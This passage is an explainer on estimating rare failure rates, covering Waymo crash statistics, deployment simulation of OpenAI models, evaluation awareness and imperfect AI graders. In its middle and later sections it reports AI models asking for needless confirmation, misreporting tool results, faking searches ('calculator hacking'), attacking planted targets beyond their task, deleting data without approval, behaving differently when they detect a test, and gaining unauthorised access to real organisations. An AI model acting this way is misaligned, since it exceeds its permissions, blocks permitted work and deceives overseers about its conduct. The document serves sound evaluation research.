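The injury result could hold despite considerable error in the data, but the serious-injury result depends on only three crashes, and Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms it. Three more would double the rate, although it would still be 90% below the human rate. Results for single cities are weaker still. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it lists as a 100% reduction. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound there is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta data alone are compatible with Waymo's cars having more serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

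The human injury rate took more work to estimate. Waymo used police crash records and mileage statistics from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, since the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raised the human rate to allow for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

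The comparison also had to count the human-driven vehicles that crashed rather than the number of human crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so a collision between two human drivers usually adds two vehicles to the human record, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

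This benchmark averages over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The UN rules set the standard of a competent and careful driver, but Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addresses this gap. It examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and included a benchmark of recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

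### What independent researchers found

Waymo collects the data, chooses the methods and publishes the results, but it also releases its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The main outside check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Operators of driverless cars must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years.

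ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. This is very close to Waymo's own figure of 82% and is the best reason to believe it. The two figures are not fully independent, because IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, enough for about two crashes at the overall human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes, so its advantage there seems to depend heavily on how serious a crash has to be before it counts.

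Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the federal crash reports of all operators and found several ways they can mislead. Operators write the accounts of their own crashes, and in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, they did not mention the injury. When Jang used a language model to classify the accounts, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact indicated that it was.

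Injury comparisons can also mislead because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among the crashes that Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones, and empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, empty seats probably explain little of the difference in crash rates.

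None of these rates accounts for fault. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months of 2025 and concluded that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably one in which a front wheel came off.

### Forecasting from 528 disengagements

Waymo's crash rates combine data from every software version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo says that dividing the miles into shorter periods would leave too little data for firm conclusions. The 82% figure is therefore an average over many versions, and the current version could be better or worse. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using other tests and a safety case, and treats the crash rates as a later check.

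Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to track a system's reliability while the system changes. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, in which control passes from the car to the human test driver. The researchers used Waymo's reports of 528 disengagements over 51 months, during which Waymo kept updating the software. They applied eight reliability growth models, which engineers had developed for conventional software under repair. Each model uses the distances driven between past disengagements to forecast the distance to the next one. The models differ in their assumptions about how much a repair helps.

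The forecasts disagreed, so the researchers compared each model's past forecasts with what had happened. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, then forecasts like that should come true about 30% of the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its past bias brought most of the forecasts closer together. The best estimate at the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

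Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A growth model extends a past trend, which the latest update may have broken. If an update made the car ten times worse, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure. Testers would find out quickly if the model tracked disengagements that happen every few thousand miles, but if it tracked fatal crashes, they would find out only after someone had died.

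Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A test driver who comes to trust the car may watch the road less closely and take over less often, so the count can fall while the risk rises. Zhao and colleagues repeated the warning in their longer 2020 paper and argued against basing any safety decision directly on the trend in disengagements. The invoice company would have the same problem if it measured its agent's safety by how often clerks corrected it.

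### The school buses

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates can miss problems such as the behaviour of Waymo's cars around school buses.

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin then documented 19 similar cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

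According to Waymo's explanation to the regulator, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the violations came from a feature designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the lights were still flashing. The recall covers software from August 20, 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the more than 100 million miles the cars had driven before then provide no evidence about it.

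Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17. Its chief safety officer said the cars now performed better than human drivers in this respect (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

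In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the violations behind the recall, so they don't change any row of the table above. Even if some had ended in a crash, the overall rate would hardly have changed, because stopped school buses make up such a small share of city driving. Testing the claim that the cars do better than human drivers would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass one. Human drivers may well do badly, judging by the five other vehicles in Austin.

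Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its good results are not evidence about freeway safety. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars drove into active construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway driving nationwide.

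### How the invoice agent compares

Crashes enter the statistics partly because people other than the operator notice them. The other driver calls the police, an insurer receives a claim, and the operator must file a federal report. Most of the invoice agent's failures would have no outside witness. A supplier who goes unpaid will complain, but one who receives somebody else's money may keep quiet, and people outside the company may never learn that the agent sent a confidential price list to the wrong address.

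The company can measure exposure in tasks, which are at least as good a unit as miles, and its logs can record the type of each task. It could count the requests to change bank details that the agent had received, which is equivalent to counting the stopped school buses that driverless cars had encountered.

Waymo could draw on public records of billions of human-driven miles, and it calculates that beyond about 100 million miles, more human data hardly makes the comparison more precise. The invoice company has no ready-made human benchmark, so it would have to audit its own clerks. If an audit of 730,000 tasks found 36 unauthorised payments, the 95% interval for the clerks' failure rate would run from about 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 15,000. That is precise enough to be useful if the auditors find nearly all of the unauthorised payments.

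The company can also set firm limits on the invoice agent's domain, starting with a few suppliers and small payments and widening gradually, much as Waymo expanded from city to city. But these limits would be less effective at keeping the domain fixed, because fraudsters will adapt to the agent. Roads also change, as the construction zones showed, but those changes aren't intended to make Waymo's cars crash.

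An invoice agent also handles too little volume to produce comparable evidence quickly. Waymo's result for serious injuries comes from a distance over which human drivers would have had 58 serious-injury crashes. At its tolerable failure rate, an invoice agent would take about eight years to produce 58 failures, far longer than any version of it lasts. Waymo also gathered its evidence while carrying passengers, after deciding on other grounds that the cars were ready, and the invoice company would likewise be paying real suppliers while it gathered its own.

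## Drawing a test sample that resembles real use

The invoice company can connect its agent to a simulated bank so that the agent doesn't pay real suppliers during the test. The company also needs test tasks, which it could write by hand, collect from cases designed to make the agent fail, take from a public dataset, or get by replaying its own past mail.

Handwritten cases can cover situations that haven't arisen yet, such as invoices from a country where the company is about to start trading. Adversarial cases, which testers choose because agents are likely to fail them, show how the agent copes with a determined fraudster. Testers can use both kinds to find faults and to compare two agents on the same tasks. Neither kind can show how often the agent will fail in use, because nobody knows what share of real tasks resembles them. Public data can give a rough estimate of that rate if the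 people who supplied it use AI much as the company does. Replayed mail can give a better estimate, provided that the simulated bank and suppliers respond as the real ones would.

### Failure rates on hard cases

OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", messages from real ChatGPT conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of new models, the company warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both rates for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4:

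| Kind of disallowed response | Failures on hard cases | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Hard-case rate ÷ rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The last column varies from 0 to 1,200, so testers can't divide the failure rate on the hard cases by a constant to get the rate in use. Graphic violence looks like a bigger problem than sexual content on the hard cases, but sexual content is eight times as common in use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard cases for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, but it produced both in real conversations.

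An agent's failure rate on hard test cases can differ from its rate in real use, which also depends on how common each kind of task is. Hard cases help to estimate how often the agent fails at a few difficult kinds of task, but not how often those kinds come up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test closer to the invoice agent's work. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and gave them the usual rules about when to ask for confirmation. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were built to cause mistakes, so these rates don't predict the invoice agent's rate in real use, where 4.3% would mean more than 31,000 unauthorised payments a year. The rates are more useful for comparisons. Without the confirmation rules, GPT-5.6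 Sol's rate was 38.0%, so the rules prevented about four-fifths of its failures on these tasks.

A perfect score on hard cases has limits too. In a hacking test, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and does not establish how Astra behaves elsewhere.

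### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a way to estimate rates in use before a model's release, which they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
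3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The unit here is a single response, whereas the invoice company counts whole tasks. Simulating only one response could miss harm that builds up over several exchanges, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from longer simulations in early experiments.

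They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another model graded the responses, and its mistakes affect both the forecasts and the rates they are compared with.

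For the first three models, the researchers applied the method after the fact. The GPT-5.4 forecast is a stricter test because they fixed it before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before they first inspected the outcomes.

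### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The method did best at predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, the real rates of different kinds of disallowed content made 13 changes, up or down, by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them correctly (92%), while scores on the hard cases predicted 7 (54%). Three of the hard cases' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any hard case, so the scores did not change.

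But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard cases were right 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some were much worse. These are a few of the clearest hits and misses for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

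| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled. A company with a limit of 5 per 100,000 would have approved the model and then exceeded its limit sevenfold.

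Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not better, and a statistical test showed no significant improvement (p = 0.66). It did better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

The simulation did better than estimates from the hard cases in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the hard-case estimates after seeing the outcomes. Their March predictions, the only ones made before release, did not do significantly better than either alternative.

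The simulation is still worth running because it can warn of a change, which is impossible if we assume the previous rate will continue. It predicted almost exactly the tripling in misreported tool results, which anyone relying on the previous rate would have missed. Calculator hacking shows that the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence than a warning.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that replay the model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any difference in the failure rate, apart from chance, must come from the simulated conditions. The difference between this replay and the original forecast, which used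 conversations with GPT-5.2, then shows the effect of the changed conversations. The two errors multiply:

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay ÷ real rate)

They can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation is realistic.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. If those had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulated conditions must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the test responses with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

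The invoice company can run the same check. It knows how its current agent handled last month's mail, so it can replay that mail to the same agent in the simulation and compare the results. Unauthorised payments would be too rare to compare, but more common errors, such as misread due dates, would show whether the simulation behaves like the real system.

When OpenAI repeated the check with GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened, so that release missed the fifth step, which holds the company accountable for its forecasts. A company that keeps improving its test should run the old version long enough to score the predictions it made with it.

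Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks that one model was in use than between successive models. But the largest changes tended to come with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in how people used ChatGPT may explain only part of the variation.

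The sampling period therefore matters. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. The invoice company has a harder choice, because a sample from its latest few weeks could miss the year-end rush. Reweighting can correct for a known change in the task mix, but only if the sample contains the relevant tasks.

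### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat model's next response depends mainly on the conversation so far, which testers can copy. An agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. If the new invoice agent looks up a purchase order that the old one never opened, testers have no recorded result to give it. Connecting it to the live accounts could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

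Williams and colleagues tried to solve this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They had a second model supply the tool results. That model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the run, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

As a check on realism, a third model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Both the simulator and the judge were versions of GPT-5.4, and a judge with the same weaknesses as the simulator may miss its errors. OpenAI reports an error rate of 42% in a later test that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

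A realistic simulation can still give the wrong failure rate, so comparisons with real use provide better evidence. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's work with the same model, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. The simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, including deleting data without approval, and monitoring of employees' real use showed increases of similar size. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use by its own staff, not by customers.

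An invoice agent's environment is probably harder to simulate than a coding agent's. For a coding agent, the simulator can run many commands on a copy of the code and return the true result. But if a new invoice agent asks a supplier a question that the old one never asked, the simulator has to make up the reply. If it made up only cooperative suppliers, the test would leave out fraudsters, who are the most important part of it.

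### Missing users and public substitutes

The ChatGPT sample left out much real use. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API requests, and conversations with attached files. At least two of these exclusions would apply to a company that connects its own software to a model and sends it scanned invoices. The published rates are therefore little evidence about such work, however large the sample, and the company would have to replay its own records instead.

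Outside researchers and regulators usually have no access to such records. To test whether public data could replace these records, the study used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Newer models wrote new final responses to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would do better.

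That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misreporting tool results. About two-thirds of the conversations in the study contained no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A regulator could use WildChat for a rough check of a chatbot's failure rates, but not an invoice agent's.

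Sheahan and Carroll also compared 11 models from several companies on WildChat and on Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is correct. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well under pressure, in which case an ordinary sample provides some evidence about dangerous situations too. The more cautious explanation is that common faults such as weak refusals largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare, severe failures.

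### Tests that look like tests

Even a sample with the right mix of invoices may contain clues that it is a test, such as suppliers with made-up names or a bank account that never runs low. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and then behaves differently, the sample does not represent real use.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as any dependence of a model's behaviour on information that correlates with testing. The paper distinguishes accidental dependence, where a model has overfitted to the format of tests, from strategic dependence, where it pursues different objectives in different settings. Either kind can distort a failure rate, even if the model is not certain that it is being tested.

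Suppose the invoice agent fails on one in a million tasks that it classifies as tests and one in 20,000 of the rest. If it correctly classifies 99% of test tasks and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its failure rate is about 1 in 670,000 in testing and 1 in 21,000 in use. It has a 64% chance of completing 300,000 test tasks without a failure, even though its failure rate in use is nearly five times the tolerable rate.

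The recognition rates in this example are close to those Williams and colleagues measured when they gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

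These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it considers while working. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

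This is good evidence that replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, at least in chats. But the comparison tested GPT-5.2 on replays of its own conversations, so it does not show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written the earlier replies. Agents may also become suspicious when something goes wrong. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists tool errors and unexpected file changes as triggers, in both real and simulated use. If so, a low average rate of suspicion could hide a high rate in the situations where failures are most likely.

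Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues, who found that altering a model's internal activity can reduce test-specific behaviour and make its outputs more like those in deployment. Such experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation between awareness and good behaviour, since difficult or suspicious tasks could cause both. When Williams and colleagues used another model to assess GPT-5.2's reasoning, awareness appeared to influence decisions more often in tests for misaligned behaviour than in simulated conversations.

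The problem remained in September 2026. The AI news publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though Astra reveals less of its reasoning. Because of this, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, doubted how much its own tests could show. OpenAI also lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its tests. That awareness weakens results such as Astra's perfect score on the planted targets.

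The invoice company would do better to replay real mail with real supplier names and check whether the agent can tell the replay from live work. It cannot just multiply its test result by a correction factor, because the effect of test awareness may differ between models and tasks.

### Failures that are too rare to appear

Replay does not make rare failures more frequent. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The invoice company's tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks is only twice that limit. It is also lower than any of the forecasts in the table for GPT-5.4, including the one that was wrong by a factor of 21.

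A new kind of failure has to be even more common before testers can count on finding it. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with a sample of about 700,000 conversations, an unknown kind of misbehaviour would have to occur about 2.9 times in 100,000 for them to be confident of catching it. The calculation assumes that their search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

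Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. At one task per conversation, the invoice company would encounter such a failure about once in 14 years, but a thousand companies of its size using the same agent would together encounter one about every five days. Weighting the sample towards dangerous tasks could help with known risks, but not with risks from abilities of the new model that the old conversations never called on.

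## Counting failures that are easily missed

Testers can also find no failures because they missed the ones that occurred, so finding none puts an upper bound only on the rate of failures they would have noticed.

Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it finds. An agent with failure rate p produces detected failures at a rate of s × p, so the earlier calculation for a run without failures gives a bound on s × p. Dividing by s gives the bound on the failure rate itself:

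upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 300,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 90,000 | 333,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 60,000 | 499,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 30,000 | 999,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million |

At 60% sensitivity, the invoice company needs 250 days of clean work instead of 150. The 60% also has to hold for the failures this agent actually produces. If reviewers find every duplicate payment but never a leaked price list, a clean run puts no upper bound on the rate of leaks.

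### Planting failures to test the detector

The company can estimate sensitivity by planting known failures among ordinary records and counting how many the reviewers find. The reviewers should not know which records are planted or how many there are.

Finding 18 of 20 failures gives an observed sensitivity of 90%, but at 95% confidence it shows only that sensitivity is at least 72%, because a detector with 72% sensitivity would still find 18 or more about one time in 20. At 72%, the company needs nearly 420,000 clean tasks. That number is slightly too low, because the bounds on sensitivity and on the failure rate can each be wrong 5% of the time. Keeping the combined risk to 5% means calculating each bound at 97.5% confidence, which lowers the supported sensitivity to 68% and raises the requirement to about 540,000 tasks.

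Planting more failures is cheaper than running more tasks. Finding 180 of 200 supports a sensitivity of about 86%.

Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, because testers can only plant what they have thought of. Suppose that half of the agent's real failures resemble the planted ones, and reviewers find 90% of those. The other half are of a kind nobody expected, and reviewers find 10%. Reviewers therefore find 50% of all real failures, but planting a thousand more of the familiar kind would only make the 90% estimate more precise. Old failures that came to light in some other way, such as through a supplier's complaint, make better test cases, although they still exclude failures that nobody has found.

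A detector's accuracy can also depend on the length of the record. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis, which its authors did not rerun, of three AI judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the real successes on the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. These errors are false alarms rather than missed failures, and Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not explain the drop. It is still a good reason to test a detector on long planted cases as well as short ones, since a disputed invoice can take a dozen emails.

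### Spot checks

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the records that the detector did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 missed failure in 1,000, or up to 300 across 300,000 tasks. That limit is 100 times the tolerable rate. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would have to read about 300,000 records, which is the whole test, and recognise every failure.

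Finding a failure would not give a precise answer either. When reviewers read 1% of the records, each failure they find represents about 100 in the full set, so a single one would put the estimated failure rate at 1 in 3,000. The estimate can therefore only be zero or at least 33 times the tolerable rate.

Ameur and colleagues nevertheless recommend random human audits as the default, because the resulting estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the AI judge is. In their simulations, auditing 12% of the runs kept the average error to about two percentage points. An error of that size is small enough for comparing agents' success rates, but it is 2,000 times the failure rate the invoice company can tolerate.

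Reviewers find more failures by reading the records where failures are likely. In the earlier task-mix example, requests to change bank details made up 1% of the tasks and caused more than 80% of the failures. Reading all 3,000 of these requests would cover most of the expected failures, while reading 3,000 random records would cover about 1% of them. This approach depends on the company knowing where failures occur, so it still needs some random checks of other records.

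### Correcting the errors of AI graders

An AI grader can read all 300,000 records, but it will miss some failures and raise some false alarms. If a is the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = s × p + a × (1 − p)

and solving for the failure rate gives

p = (flagged share − a) ÷ (s − a)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for AI graders and estimating s and a from a calibration set, which is a sample of records with known correct labels.

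The correction works reasonably well for common errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On the calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. If a grader detected misread due dates with the same accuracy and flagged 10% of the company's invoices, the corrected rate would be 8.1%.

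When failures are as rare as unauthorised payments, false alarms far outnumber them. At its false-alarm rate of 3 in 94, the grader would raise about 9,600 false alarms in 300,000 tasks, while an agent failing at the tolerable rate would produce three real failures. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 3,000 false alarms. The education company MagicSchool had this problem with the 21 AI graders that check its products. According to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), once real failures became rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate produced enough false alarms to outnumber them and overwhelm the analysts.

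Subtracting the false alarms statistically requires an extremely precise estimate of a. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit r when the grader is imperfect. The agent passes if the flagged share is below

a + (s − a) × r − 1.64 × √V

where V combines the sampling error in the flagged share with the uncertainty about s and a. One of their illustrations uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels. The invoice company's limit is 25,000 times lower. With s at 87% and a at 1%, an agent at the tolerable rate raises the flagged share from 1% to just 1.00086%. To give even a perfect agent an even chance of passing, people would have to check more than 360 million harmless tasks, about 500 years of the agent's work.

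At a 1% false-alarm rate and five minutes a record, people can read every flagged record in 250 hours, compared with 25,000 for the whole test. This review keeps false alarms out of the count, so the company can go back to 3 ÷ (s × n), where s is the combined sensitivity of the grader and the reviewers. If the grader flags 90% of real failures and the reviewers recognise 80% of those, s is 72%.

Reviewers who have dismissed 500 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

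Asking the grader several times does not reliably help. A majority vote of three independent attempts raises a 90% chance of spotting a certain kind of failure to 97%, but lowers a 30% chance to 22%. MagicSchool's panels of graders stop as soon as one grader passes a record, which saves money but can lower sensitivity. A panel of three working this way would find only 73% of failures if each grader independently found 90%. MagicSchool guards against this with a pool of severe failures that its graders should always catch.

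A calibration for one model may also be wrong for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges' accuracy by s − a, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. In the worse of Fiedler's two subjects, using one calibration for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The invoice company should therefore repeat its planted failures for each new version of the agent, even if the grader stays the same.

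### Anthropic's search for missed incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The tests asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. In some runs a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in six of them a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of these six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

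The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only on July 24, the day after it began looking. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had known about the open connection. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards.

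Someone who relied on complaints would have counted no incidents in 141,006 runs and calculated an upper bound of 1 in 47,000 on the incident rate. The search then found incidents at that same rate, so the supposed upper bound only matched what had already happened. When almost nobody is in a position to notice a failure, the share of failures noticed, s, is close to zero, and the bound 3 ÷ (s × n) is too large to be useful.

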